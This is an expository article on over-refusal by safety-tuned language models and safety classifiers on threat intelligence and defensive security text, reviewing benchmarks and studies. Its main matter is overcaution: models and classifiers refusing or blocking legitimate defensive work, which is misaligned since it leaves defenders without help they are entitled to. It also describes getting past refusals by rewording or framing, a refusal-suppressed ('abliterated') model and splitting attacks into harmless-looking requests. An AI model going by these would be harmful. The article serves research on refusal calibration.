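# Over-refusal and false positives on threat intelligence text in safety-tuned models

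## Threat intelligence text and the three places where a model can reject it

Over-refusal occurs when an AI system turns away legitimate work because it resembles something harmful. The system may be a language model trained to decline dangerous requests, or a separate program that screens the model's input and output. Such errors are likely in computer security because network defenders and attackers have to describe the same events in much the same words. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, found that safety-tuned models refuse authorised defensive tasks when the wording overlaps with that of an attack.

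This overlap is greater in threat intelligence reports than in most defensive writing. After an intrusion, a security company or a government agency writes down who was behind it, how they worked and what traces they left, so that other organisations can look for the same traces. Johnson, Badger and colleagues (2016) write in *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, that the aim is for "one organization's detection to become another's prevention", a phrase they credit to Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security. This only works if the report describes the attack accurately, and accurate descriptions of attacks closely resemble what developers build safety systems to catch.

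### What a threat report contains

*Towards Effective Identification of Attack Techniques in Cyber Threat Intelligence Reports* (Nguyen, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) lists four usual components of a report: descriptions of the threats, profiles of the attackers, indicators of compromise, and recommended countermeasures. An indicator of compromise is a trace of an intrusion that defenders can search for, such as a domain name, a server's IP address, or the hash of a malicious file (a short string, computed from the file's contents, that identifies it). Many of the servers in such lists are used for command and control (C2), the channel through which attackers direct machines they have already compromised.

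Analysts describe attackers' behaviour using the shared vocabulary of ATT&CK, a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the attacker's reason for an action, such as getting passwords. A technique is the way of achieving it, and a procedure is a particular use of a technique observed in a real attack. The October 2026 edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 finer sub-techniques for business networks, alongside 703 detection strategies. MITRE draws the catalogue mainly from public threat reports, and analysts use it to label new ones. In April 2026, MITRE split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to that month's edition of *Updates* (2026), so older reports carry a name that the current catalogue no longer uses.

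An invented example shows how these parts combine. It uses a dummy hash, and a domain and IP address reserved for documentation.

> (1) In March the group emailed a false invoice to finance staff at a logistics firm, and one employee opened the attachment (Initial Access: Spearphishing Attachment, T1566.001). (2) The attachment installed a small program, which created a scheduled task to restart itself after every reboot (Persistence). (3) The program then contacted updates.example at 192.0.2.10 once an hour for instructions (Command and Control). (4) Over two days the group copied contract files to the same server (Exfiltration). (5) Defenders should search their logs for that domain, that address and the file hash DUMMY-HASH-01, and raise an alert whenever a document viewer starts a command-line program.

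Sentences 1 and 4 mostly describe attacker behaviour. Sentence 5 serves only detection. Sentences 2 and 3 do both. The scheduled task keeps the attacker on the machine, and a defender can find it there. The attacker chose the hourly contact, which also creates a pattern in network traffic that may still be useful after the attacker moves to a new domain and the old indicator becomes worthless. If an editor cut every sentence about attacker behaviour, only sentence 5 would remain, and it would refer to a domain and an address without explaining them.

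ATT&CK has the same mixture. MITRE's *Phishing* (2020), the entry for the technique in sentence 1, explains that attackers change icons and file extensions to make a program look like a document, and that they may include the password to a zip file in the email to get the file past mail scanners. The entry also lists seven mitigations and a detection strategy that links a suspicious email to a new file on disk, then to an unusual process, then to outbound traffic.

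Real reports are longer than the example, and a smaller share of their text describes the attack. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) uses 350 reports that average 3,009 words. Nguyen and colleagues mention a 42-page report with only a few paragraphs on the attack. A system that classifies a whole report may therefore be reacting to a very small part of it.

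### Refusal training, safety classifiers and pretraining filters

*Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could also be used for censorship, distinguishes controls on pretraining data, controls that developers add in later training, and controls that run while people use the model. Each kind of control can reject threat intelligence text, with quite different consequences.

Refusal training changes the model itself. Developers typically start from a detailed written policy, derive examples from it with human and machine help, and train the model to refuse what the policy rules out (Linder, Segal and colleagues, *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, 2026). The model's input is the whole conversation, including any report the user has pasted in, but refusals seem to depend mostly on the user's own request. *A New Framework for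 Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) proposes that models should always refuse offensive work in settings such as healthcare and power grids, and found that current refusals depend almost entirely on the request and hardly at all on the setting. Phrasing also affects refusals. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests for identical actions, and all three refused one and complied with the other because the preambles differed.

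When the model refuses, the user gets a message declining the task. An analyst can usually get around a false refusal (a refusal of a legitimate request) easily by rewording the question, explaining the context or trying another model. Campbell and colleagues point out that an automated defensive agent may have no way around a refusal, because it cannot rephrase or retry. The model keeps the tendency that caused the refusal until the developer retrains it.

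A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that labels text as hazardous or not while the main model is running. It can check much more than the user's latest message. Anthropic's Claude help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, says that its classifiers also check memory, connected services, web search results and files, among other things. An analyst with a harmless question can therefore trigger the classifier by attaching a threat report, or because the model found one on the web. Anthropic then either blocks the request or sends it to a less capable model, which is called fallback, and tells the user about the switch. The user can edit the message, try again and report the error, but a flagged passage that stays in the conversation may trigger the classifier again. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* says that a block does not by itself mean that the user has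 broken the rules. The developer can correct a classifier without retraining the main model.

A pretraining filter removes selected documents or passages from the text on which a developer first trains a model, before there is any user. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology with possible weapons uses by scoring each suspect document with a classifier and dropping those above a cutoff. Such a classifier receives only the document, with no question, account history or stated reason for reading it, so only the text itself can show that a defender wrote it for other defenders. If the filter works on whole documents, a few paragraphs can cause it to remove forty pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to limit this kind of loss by removing single tokens (words or fragments of words). In their tests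 with medical text, token filtering suppressed medical knowledge as well as document filtering did, and it did less damage to knowledge of neighbouring biology.

Pretraining filters can make mistakes without anyone being alerted. *DETER* (2026), another study that used medicine as its test subject, describes two errors: a hazardous document that the filter misses stays available for ordinary training, while a harmless one that it flags takes useful knowledge out. The second error shows up months later, if at all, as a model that knows less than it should about some subject. To restore the knowledge, somebody with access to the model's weights has to train it further on the missing text, which could be slow. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on the removed subject. The researchers wanted this resistance as a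 defense against attackers, but a developer who had removed the wrong documents might run into it too.

The same filtered models could still use information in the prompt, which is a partial remedy. An analyst could give such a model a kind of threat report that was absent from its training and get some work out of it, though the model would lack the background that thousands of similar reports would have supplied. Filtering errors can also spread to other models. *Position* observes that whoever filters public data indirectly shapes every other model that learns from it, possibly without their developers knowing.

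### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier gives each of 120 documents a score between 0 and 1 and flags those above a threshold of 0.5. Human reviewers have judged 20 of the documents hazardous and 100 acceptable.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 15 (true positives) | 5 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Acceptable | 10 (false positives) | 90 (true negatives) | 100 |

The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable items that the classifier flags, here 10 of 100, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are hazardous, here 15 of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of hazardous items that the classifier flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The first two are easy to confuse, but here the classifier flags 10% of acceptable items while 40% of its flags are wrong. Unlike the other two measures, precision depends on how common hazardous text is in the collection.

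Moving the threshold shifts all three.

| Threshold | Hazardous items flagged | Acceptable items flagged | False-positive rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 of 20 | 2 of 100 | 2% | 83% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 15 of 20 | 10 of 100 | 10% | 60% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 18 of 20 | 30 of 100 | 30% | 38% | 90% |

Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so recall and the false-positive rate rise or stay the same. Precision usually falls because the newly flagged documents have lower scores.

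Developers often accept more false positives on purpose. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier could filter effectively, given enough pretraining compute, if they lowered its threshold to trade precision for recall. O'Brien and colleagues say they erred on the side of over-filtering to reduce false negatives. For deployed models, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably benign requests that Anthropic deliberately blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier launch. In each case, the reasoning is that one missed item might do serious damage, while losing one benign item seems minor. But the additional false positives come from the benign text closest to the hazardous class, and in computer security much of that text is defensive writing.

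A classifier's false positive rate also depends on whether errors are counted per request, per session or per document. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate requests, and the errors were independent, a session of 50 legitimate requests would have about a 40% chance of at least one interruption (1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39). This is only a rough guide, because the same attached file stays in the conversation and real errors therefore cluster. Still, the per-session rate can be forty times the per-request rate for the same classifier and user. The per-document rate is a separate measure, and neither of the other two can substitute for it.

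### Two meanings of "false positive"

All these measures depend on first sorting the items into hazardous and acceptable, and people disagree about how to sort threat intelligence. The invented passage above is an easy case, because nobody could mount an attack from it. It would be harder if the analyst had printed the complete source code of the program in sentence 2 so that other defenders could write detection rules for it. A flag on that report would be a false positive if reports are judged by purpose, since this one is defensive, but a true positive if they are judged by content, since it contains working malware that a criminal could copy and run.

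Linder and colleagues argue for judging requests by content. Anyone can claim a defensive purpose, and a model generally cannot tell from a request whether the claim is honest, so they had experts label requests by technical substance and ignore stated intent. They define content as more than attack vocabulary, and stress that a match with an ATT&CK technique does not imply malice. They compare two requests for ways to make software start automatically, one on Windows and one on a Cisco Meraki network device. ATT&CK files both under the same technique, but their framework rates the Windows request as less risky, less difficult, and much more common among legitimate users. Such a rule would probably accept most of a threat report and reject the source code. But it applies to requests, and one of its five criteria, how often legitimate users ask for such a thing, has no obvious equivalent for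 a document on the web.

Anthropic's categories depend more on purpose. Anthropic sorts cyber activity into four classes. It treats log analysis, incident response, malware reverse engineering and high-level descriptions of attacks as benign, and prohibits command and control (C2), phishing that delivers malware, and the evasion of defences. A report on the invented intrusion would discuss C2 and phishing in order to help with incident response, so it has elements of both the benign and prohibited classes. If the report comes with a request, the request can in principle settle which class applies. Even then, Anthropic warned on its *Cyber Verification Program* page in October 2026 that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis by users it has not verified. A bare document comes with no request, and the purposes of its future readers are unknown.

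The choice of definition changes the reported numbers. For example, four of the ten false positives in the first table might be defensive reports with working attack code. If reviewers who judge by content move those four into the hazardous row, the false-positive rate drops from 10% to about 6% (6 of 96), precision rises from 60% to 76% (19 of 25), and recall rises from 75% to 79% (19 of 24). The classifier has still flagged the same 25 documents.

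## Refusals of defenders' questions: CyberSecEval 2 and a student defence competition

Early tests of language models in computer security measured whether a model would help an attacker, so a developer could raise a model's score by making it refuse more. *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests that Meta published that April, added a false refusal rate, which is the percentage of benign prompts that a model refuses because it mistakes them for unsafe ones.

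Meta's researchers already had a set of attack requests covering ten categories of attacker behaviour from ATT&CK, and a second language model that judged whether the answers complied. Many such requests are ambiguous. For example, either an administrator or an intruder might ask for help scanning a network's ports. To measure false refusals, the researchers wrote "borderline" prompts, which were benign but might look malicious to a model, on a wide range of security topics, including defence. They then plotted the share of attack requests each model refused on the horizontal axis and its false refusal rate on the vertical axis. The best position is the lower right corner, where a model refuses attack requests but answers borderline prompts. A model that refuses everything lands in the upper right, and one that answers everything lands in the lower left.

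Several models refused fewer than 15% of the benign prompts, but CodeLlama-70B, a Meta programming model, refused 70%. It refused attack requests about as often as other leading models of the time, so its many false refusals gave little extra protection. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that the trade-off was small, and that many models could answer borderline requests while refusing most attacks. The models were most likely to refuse attack requests about evading detection and running malicious code, which are common subjects of threat reports.

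Refusal rates do not transfer well from one test to another. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed thirteen public sets of malicious-code prompts, including the CyberSecEval family. None came with a standard statistic for how far raters agreed on what was a refusal, and the sets differed so much that the same refusal rate measured different things. For example, some prompts ask how a keylogger (a program that records keystrokes) works, while others ask for a working keylogger. In an unpublished test they describe, thirteen coding models refused nearly all the requests for explanations, but their refusal rates for the matching requests for code were 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points lower. Threat intelligence needs the opposite pattern, because analysts mostly need explanations and attackers need working programs.

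### General over-refusal tests and their successors

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, built a much larger test, mostly by machine. They had a lightly restricted open model write toxic prompts and rewrite each one into five harmless prompts that still looked objectionable. They kept those that a majority of three other models judged safe. This left 80,000 prompts in ten categories, such as violence, privacy and self-harm, none specific to computer security. Across 32 models, those that refused more toxic prompts generally also refused more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. On a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 43.8% and GPT-4o 6.7%. These rates are higher than an ordinary user would see, because the subset contains only prompts that several large models had already refused.

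Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each of 500 expert-written harmful requests with a benign one on a similar topic. For example, a request for a plan to repeat a crime might be paired with one for a historical account of it. The same distinction matters for threat reports, but the benchmark covers weapons, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activity, with no separate category for computer security. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 21.1% of the benign requests, compared with 1.7% for GPT-4o and 2.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. It also had a much lower risk score for dangerous help, at 13 out of 100, compared with 47 for GPT-4o and 45 for Llama.

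Researchers have since moved to scores that combine both errors. A common one, Youden's J, adds the share of harmful requests refused to the share of benign requests answered, and subtracts 1. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses everything or answers everything scores 0. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which uses biology prompts, Grok 4.20 had a higher J than Claude Opus 4.7 while refusing about half as often. Kimi K2.6 refused more than any other model and scored close to zero.

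In November 2026, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues applied the same formula to computer security in *CyberDualEval*. They took 430 pieces of vulnerable software and wrote three requests about each: to find and explain a flaw, to write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and to write an exploit that uses the flaw for an attack. Security experts rated each proof of concept from 1 to 4, with higher scores for those that would take less work to turn into an attack. *CyberDualEval* counted all explanations as safe, along with proofs of concept rated 1 or 2, which gave 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

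Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. Claude Opus 5.5 answered the fewest safe requests, and its score implies it refused nearly half of the 430 requests to find and explain a flaw. GPT-6 Astra had the highest J, 0.724, but a fixed rule that answered every request for an explanation and refused everything else would have scored 0.733. Providers' filters, including automatic fallback to a weaker model, accounted for 5,586 of the 5,614 refusals by closed models. A safety classifier, rather than the model itself, therefore caused most of the refusals of safe requests. These tasks concern software flaws, and other benchmarks test how 2026 models handle intrusion investigations.

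### The competition study

The prompts in all these tests came from researchers or from other models. Campbell and colleagues, most of them at the AI data company Scale AI, instead used questions that teams of students had asked while defending live systems against professional attackers in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Their study, published in March 2026, covers 2,390 conversations, each with one question and one answer. The answers came from three 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers counted 291 refusals, or 12.2%.

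| Model | Competition questions refused | Benign *Fortress* prompts refused | *OR-Bench* hard prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% | 21.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama 70B | 6.6% (version 3.3) | 2.2% (version 3.3) | 3.0% (version 3.1) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the students about as often as it refused benign prompts in *Fortress*. GPT-4o refused the students six times as often as it refused those prompts, and Llama three times as often. Those two models may refuse security questions more readily than questions about crime and weapons. The gap may also come from how refusals were detected, since Scale AI used a language model to find them in *Fortress*, while the competition study searched for set phrases. The models also probably did not all answer the same questions, which weakens the comparison between them, because each conversation holds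 one answer and 2,390 does not divide evenly by three.

The differences between tasks were larger. The models refused 43.8% of questions about system hardening (making a system harder to break into), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about vulnerability assessment, 18.9% about incident response and none about log analysis. Campbell and colleagues conclude that defenders lose help where they need it most.

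### What the study counted as a refusal

Campbell and colleagues set out to produce a single count of outright refusals, polite deflections, and "degraded assistance", meaning generic advice that avoids useful detail. In practice, their program searched each answer for phrases such as "I can't help", "I'm unable to", "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", and one match was enough to count it as a refusal. If a student asked about a strange scheduled task and the model replied that it was potentially malicious and explained how to remove it, the program would record a refusal. Questions about malware are especially likely to produce such answers. An answer that included "I'm unable to log in to your server" and then listed the right commands would also count as a refusal.

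Three of the researchers checked the program by labelling 200 answers themselves. They agreed well with one another (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement), which is more than the prompt sets in Young and Moody's review could show. The program labelled 50% of the answers as refusals, the human majority labelled 35% as refusals, and the two agreed on 80% of the answers. This means that 35 answers were refusals according to the program but not the majority, and 5 were refusals according to the majority but not the program.

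| | Humans: refusal | Humans: no refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program: refusal | 65 | 35 | 100 |
| Program: no refusal | 5 | 95 | 100 |

About a third of the refusals that the program found were therefore not refusals. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds, but the rates may not be, because the program also missed some refusals. They describe the sample as random, yet the program found refusals in half of it and in only 12.2% of the full collection, so refusals must have been heavily over-represented. If the sample's error rates held throughout the collection, 65% of the 291 recorded refusals would be real, or about 189, and 5% of the other 2,099 answers would be missed refusals, or about 105. That makes 294 refusals, almost exactly the published total. This is only a rough estimate, because the 5% rests on five answers. The overall rate could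 be about right because the two kinds of error cancel, but the rates for particular tasks could be well off in either direction.

The task labels also have problems. A second set of patterns assigned each question to the first matching task in a fixed order, from malware analysis at the top to log analysis at the bottom. A question about malware traces in a log would count as malware analysis. Log analysis kept only the questions that matched none of the seven other tasks, and unsurprisingly, the models answered those. The study also does not give the number of questions per task, so 43.8% could mean 7 refusals out of 16 questions, and 34.3% could mean 12 out of 35. The exact percentages deserve little trust, but the ranking of tasks by refusal rate may well be real, since questions about malware sound more dangerous than questions about logs.

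### Why keywords matter and still predict little

In the study's best-known result, the models refused 30.5% of questions containing at least one of eleven words, including "exploit", "payload", "shell", "bypass" and "C2", and 11.2% of the rest, a ratio of 2.72. But the researchers did little better than chance when they tried to predict refusals from such words together with statements of authorisation.

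They measured prediction by AUC, the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen refused question a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The words and authorisation statements scored 0.572. Embeddings, lists of numbers representing a text's meaning, scored 0.827.

The two results fit together once it is clear how rare the keywords were. If *p* is the share of questions that contained one, the published rates require

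0.305*p* + 0.112(1 − *p*) = 0.122

so *p* is 0.010 / 0.193, or about 5%. If the comparison covered all 2,390 conversations, only one pair of whole numbers reproduces the rates: 118 questions with a keyword, of which the models refused 36. The other 255 refusals, about seven in eight, came from questions with none of the eleven words. Even the 36 are not all due to the keywords, because at the ordinary rate of 11.2% the models would have refused about 13 of those questions anyway.

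The keyword predictor's AUC is low because few questions contain a keyword. A keyword appeared in 36 of 291 refused questions (12.4%) and in 82 of 2,099 answered ones (3.9%). For a yes-or-no predictor like this, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two shares, which gives 0.54. Questions with a keyword were refused nearly three times as often as those without one, but in most pairs of a refused and an answered question, neither contains a keyword and the predictor can only guess. The task labels did little better, with an AUC of 0.569, which suggests that the tasks with very high refusal rates held few questions.

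Campbell and colleagues infer from the embeddings that models refuse questions whose meaning lies close to harmful content. They found that 32.7% of the ten nearest neighbours of a refused question were also refused, compared with 12.3% of those of an answered question. Their explanation is plausible, but embeddings also capture other features, such as subject and phrasing. Students may also have repeated refused questions in similar words, which would place refused questions near each other even if harmful content played no part. The researchers do not describe removing near-duplicates.

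The study also does not show that the keywords caused the refusals. Its abstract describes the questions without keywords as "semantically equivalent" to those with them, but the researchers compared different questions as the students had written them. Answering a question about a payload may be riskier than answering one about a firewall rule. The researchers describe a causal test of keywords in an appendix, but the instruction printed there told a language model to remove statements of authorisation and keep the offensive vocabulary. Testing the effect of a keyword would require putting the same question to the same model with and without it.

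### Stated authorisation

The models refused 21.8% of questions that contained a sign of authorisation, such as "blue team" (the defending side) or the competition's name, and 11.6% of the others. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may mark the request as sensitive, or that the models may have learned to distrust such claims because attackers often make them falsely. Either would be a problem for automated defensive agents, because their standing instructions usually state their role and authority.

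The evidence is thin, however. The published rates imply that only about 5% or 6% of the questions contained a sign of authorisation. The list of signs included "our network", which is weak evidence of authority, and "defender", which presumably also matched Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program. A model might refuse a question about switching off Windows Defender because of its content alone. Questions with both an attack keyword and a sign of authorisation had the highest refusal rate in the study, 50.0%, but the published percentages imply that this was 5 refusals out of 10 questions.

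The rewording test is closer to an experiment. The researchers had a language model rewrite refused questions without the sign of authorisation, and the refusal rate for that group fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, or 10 to 12 fewer refusals. Some of the fall might have happened without rewording, because a model can refuse a question once and answer it the next time. If the researchers retried only refused questions, as their description suggests, the rate could not have gone up. They do not report resending the original questions unchanged for comparison.

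Their one printed example also changes more than the authorisation. A student asked Llama for a "sprayer", a tool that tries default passwords on every web application in a network, for a competition try-out and "to train our cyber athletes". Llama refused. It complied when the rewritten question asked for the same tool for "a cybersecurity challenge", to improve the user's own skills. The rewritten question still mentions a contest but gives a different purpose.

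Saebo and colleagues ran a better-controlled test on newer models. They put one of four introductions before otherwise identical requests from 50 of their tasks. One introduction said the user was on the software's security team, another said the user was testing a client's system with written permission, and the other two mentioned coursework and a benchmark. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and an open DeepSeek model barely changed. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 39 of 73 safe requests (53.4%) with no introduction and 27 to 37 (37.0% to 50.7%) with one. GPT-5.6 Terra instead became more willing to answer risky requests, and its rate of correct refusals fell from 54.5% to as low as 20.8%.

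The coursework introduction produced the largest change in both cases, and each figure comes from a single run. Still, the pattern in the competition data appears to be specific to particular models and their filters. A defender who explains the situation may get less help from one product, more from another, and the same from a third.

### Judging intent or judging content

Campbell and colleagues want safety systems to judge the user's intent instead of reacting to vocabulary. Since a claim of good intent proves little, they propose training models on past over-refusals and having them consider more of the conversation. They also point out that authorisation in real security work is explicit, depends on a person's role and leaves a record that others can check.

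Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the security company Irregular, published their content-based framework in February 2026 as an alternative to judging intent. One request in their study was to use Amazon cloud credentials to find and download files with "password" or "key" in their names, then erase the last day of audit logs. Three leading models complied with it but refused a web-scraping request full of words such as "bypass", "decrypt" and "harvest".

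To make such decisions more consistent, Linder and colleagues rate each request on five scales: how much of an attack the model would carry out, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the answer would supply, how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests. They illustrate the first scale with a private Python program. Checking it for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, looking for common security flaws contributes a little, and writing exploits for those flaws contributes much more. Finding vulnerable targets on the internet and running the exploits as well would amount to carrying out nearly the whole attack. An analyst's question about how a piece of malware survives a reboot would rate near the bottom of this scale, even if its vocabulary were alarming.

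Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a summary of the framework, presents it as a way to compare offensive and defensive value rather than sort requests into offensive and not offensive. A developer still has to decide which requests to refuse, and a strict policy brings back false refusals. The strictest example policy allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. It would refuse a request to review a company's domain-name settings and suggest better protection. The experts rated that request as contributing nothing or almost nothing to an attack and as significantly useful for defence, but rated its potential harm as medium.

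Content is also hard to rate consistently. Linder and colleagues relied on experts, who sometimes disagreed, and call the frequency scale highly subjective. *CyberDualEval*, whose 1-to-4 scale also rates content by how far it would advance an attack, gives some idea of how often raters disagree. Pairs of experts gave a proof of concept the same score 52.5% of the time and agreed on whether it was safe or risky 82.4% of the time. Current products do not follow such a scale closely. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, refused more of the lower-risk proofs of concept (93.0%) than of the higher-risk ones (75.8%).

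An attacker can also split an attack into requests that each look harmless. Linder and colleagues accept that rating one request at a time will miss this, and that developers also need to look across requests. The proposal to use more of the conversation has an advantage here, but an attacker can invent a convincing conversation as easily as a convincing introduction.

For single questions like the students', the question's content seems the better guide. A system that ignored claims of authorisation could not penalise the students for making them, and it could explain how an attack works without first deciding who was asking. It might still refuse the password sprayer, since an intruder could use the tool equally well. Cases like that need evidence from outside the prompt, and the two groups nearly agree on this point. Linder and colleagues suggest giving verified users wider access, which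 would supply the checkable authorisation that Campbell and colleagues find missing from current models.

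## Threat reports and hacker-forum posts as input: extraction studies and Llama Guard 3

A request to summarise a threat report is harmless, but the report itself describes attacks. Refusals seem to depend mostly on the request, so a model trained to refuse harmful requests should usually comply. A safety classifier that checks the report might still block the request. Researchers have given models hundreds of real threat reports, but mostly to measure how accurately the models extract information from them.

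### Summaries and extraction from real reports

*Time for aCTIon* (Siracusano, Sanvito and colleagues, 2023) estimates that an analyst needs three to ten hours to turn one threat report into a structured record of the attacker, malware, targets and techniques. The paper's system automates this work by having GPT-3.5 condense each report and then extract these items. It did better than earlier tools on a set of 204 reports.

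Three later studies recorded many kinds of failure on similar tasks, but none reported a count of refusals. Some refusals may have occurred, but each study's published scores limit how many there could have been.

Mezzi and colleagues gave whole reports to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 and asked for the attacker group, the start date of its campaign, the vulnerabilities it exploited and how it gained access. The models found 87% to 90% of the vulnerabilities they should have extracted (recall), but only 67% to 72% of those they extracted were correct (precision). They often extracted too much because a report on one campaign usually mentions others. Mezzi and colleagues also found that some answers changed when they repeated the same request, and that GPT-4o's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy.

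Each of these reports concerns one group's campaign, so a model that refused a report would miss one group name. GPT-4o missed 13% of the names and the other two models missed 11%, so they refused at most those shares of the reports. The true shares may be much smaller, because precision for group names equalled recall in all three models, and a response that names no group lowers recall but not precision. This argument fails if the scoring program counted a blank as a wrong name. The models had to answer in a fixed data format, so a refusal could well have come back as a blank.

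Nguyen and colleagues asked three sizes of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, to find the ATT&CK techniques in six reports of under 500 words each. One report, on a group called FIN6, contained 24 techniques. The largest Llama 2 found two of them and listed 19 that were not there. All 18 answers listed at least five wrong techniques, so none was an outright refusal.

For longer reports, Nguyen and colleagues used a two-step method like that of Siracusano and colleagues. GPT-3.5 summarised each report, and a small classifier then matched sentences in the summary to the 50 most common techniques. Summarising helped slightly. Retraining the classifier on more balanced data raised the median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by about seven percentage points. But the researchers scored only the final labels, so if GPT-3.5 had declined to summarise a report or left out how the attack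 worked, the missing techniques would have looked like classifier errors. GPT-3.5 also wrote extra training examples of rare techniques. Refusals seem more likely there, because the task is to describe an attack, but the researchers don't report a refusal count for either step.

### Triage and drafting at Microsoft

*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) bases its tests on the daily work of threat analysts at Microsoft. In the triage test, a model reads an article and decides whether it contains enough about a threat to deserve further work. The researchers tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and two models they had trained further on security data. They published only precision and recall, but if the test covered all 488 articles in the set, those figures fit only one set of whole-number counts, in which the experts had accepted 99 articles.

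| Model, given the full article | Relevant articles accepted | Other articles accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99 of 99 | 227 of 389 |
| o3-mini | 92 of 99 | 150 of 389 |
| GPT-4o, further trained | 97 of 99 | 260 of 389 |
| GPT-4o-mini, further trained | 99 of 99 | 235 of 389 |

Unless the scoring program mistook refusals for acceptances, GPT-4o refused none of the 99 relevant articles and o3-mini refused at most seven. Either model could have refused any number of the other 389 articles, because a refusal there would have counted as a correct rejection and made the model look more precise.

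The models also drafted parts of the finished report. Only 28% of the ATT&CK techniques GPT-4o listed were correct, and it found 23% of those the experts had listed. For o3-mini, the figures were 35% and 18%. In one case, a model mistook the identifier of a software change for the hash of a malicious file, which would have wasted the time of any analyst who searched for it.

GPT-4o's profiles of attacker groups did especially badly, with average scores between 1.1 and 2.0 out of 5 on six criteria. In one profile, it wrote only that the group WIRTE had links to Hamas and the Gaza Cybergang, but the experts wanted the group's history, usual targets and methods. This resembles the "degraded assistance" that Campbell and colleagues set out to count as refusal. Chen and colleagues attribute it to a lack of expertise instead, and their other results support that explanation. GPT-4o scored between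 3.4 and 3.9 when it explained how incidents had happened, which involves more detail about attacks than a profile does. If safety training had made the model vague, the explanations should have suffered at least as much as the profiles.

### How scoring hides refusals

Automatic scoring easily hides refusals. *Minerva* (Alam, Piplai and colleagues, 2026) trains models on 16 threat intelligence tasks with standard answers, such as the ATT&CK technique that a detection rule looks for. A program extracts the model's final answer and scores it from 0 to 1 against the correct one. A refusal contains no final answer, so it would normally score 0, the same as a wrong answer.

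Their method also has a step that researchers could use to tell the two apart. When a model produces no fully correct answer in eight attempts, the training program usually gives the right answer to a slowly updated copy of the model and asks it for a short explanation. Filters then check the explanation for signs of the leaked answer and for poor quality before the model trains on it. Such a check examines the wording as well as the final label, so it could record refusals as a separate defect. Published results could then list correct answers, wrong answers, blanks and refusals separately.

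Some researchers avoid refusals by using a model altered to suppress them. *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (Bossi, Saccani and colleagues, 2026) used one such model, an "abliterated" version of Google's Gemma 3, to label attack techniques. In a test on 105 security vendors' reports that experts had already labelled, the model found 46.4% of the techniques in the expert labels, and only 19% of those it listed were right. Errors in labelling techniques are therefore common even when refusals play little or no part. The paper does not report the same test with the unaltered Gemma 3, so it does not show how much refusals would have affected the results.

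The ceilings for GPT-4o and o3-mini do not apply to current products. Those models came out before Anthropic added its current cyber classifiers to Claude, and users have since complained that a model would not read a blog post. An extraction study of such a product would need to record blocked requests and switches to a weaker model, as well as refusals by the model itself.

### Llama Guard 3 on dark-web documents

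Bossi and colleagues also ran a safety classifier directly on text from the dark web. They wanted a filter that would let through discussions of hacking, which are useful for threat intelligence, and block material about drugs, weapons, pornography and other prohibited subjects. In an appendix, they compared their filter with Llama Guard 3 8B, an open safety classifier from Meta.

Llama Guard is a language model that takes a list of hazard categories and the text to be judged as input, so developers can change the categories without retraining it. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard*, it outputs either "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories that apply.

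The test documents came from a collection of 10,000 dark-web documents that *Shedding New Light on the Language of the Dark Web* (2022) introduced. Annotators had sorted the collection into ten subjects and labelled 649 documents as hacking. That label covers hacking tools, guides, groups and services, as well as malware, exploits and botnets (networks of hijacked machines). Bossi and colleagues used 470 documents, with up to 200 about hacking and up to 30 on each of the other nine subjects. In the comparison, they counted a "safe" verdict as accepting the document as relevant and an "unsafe" verdict as rejecting it.

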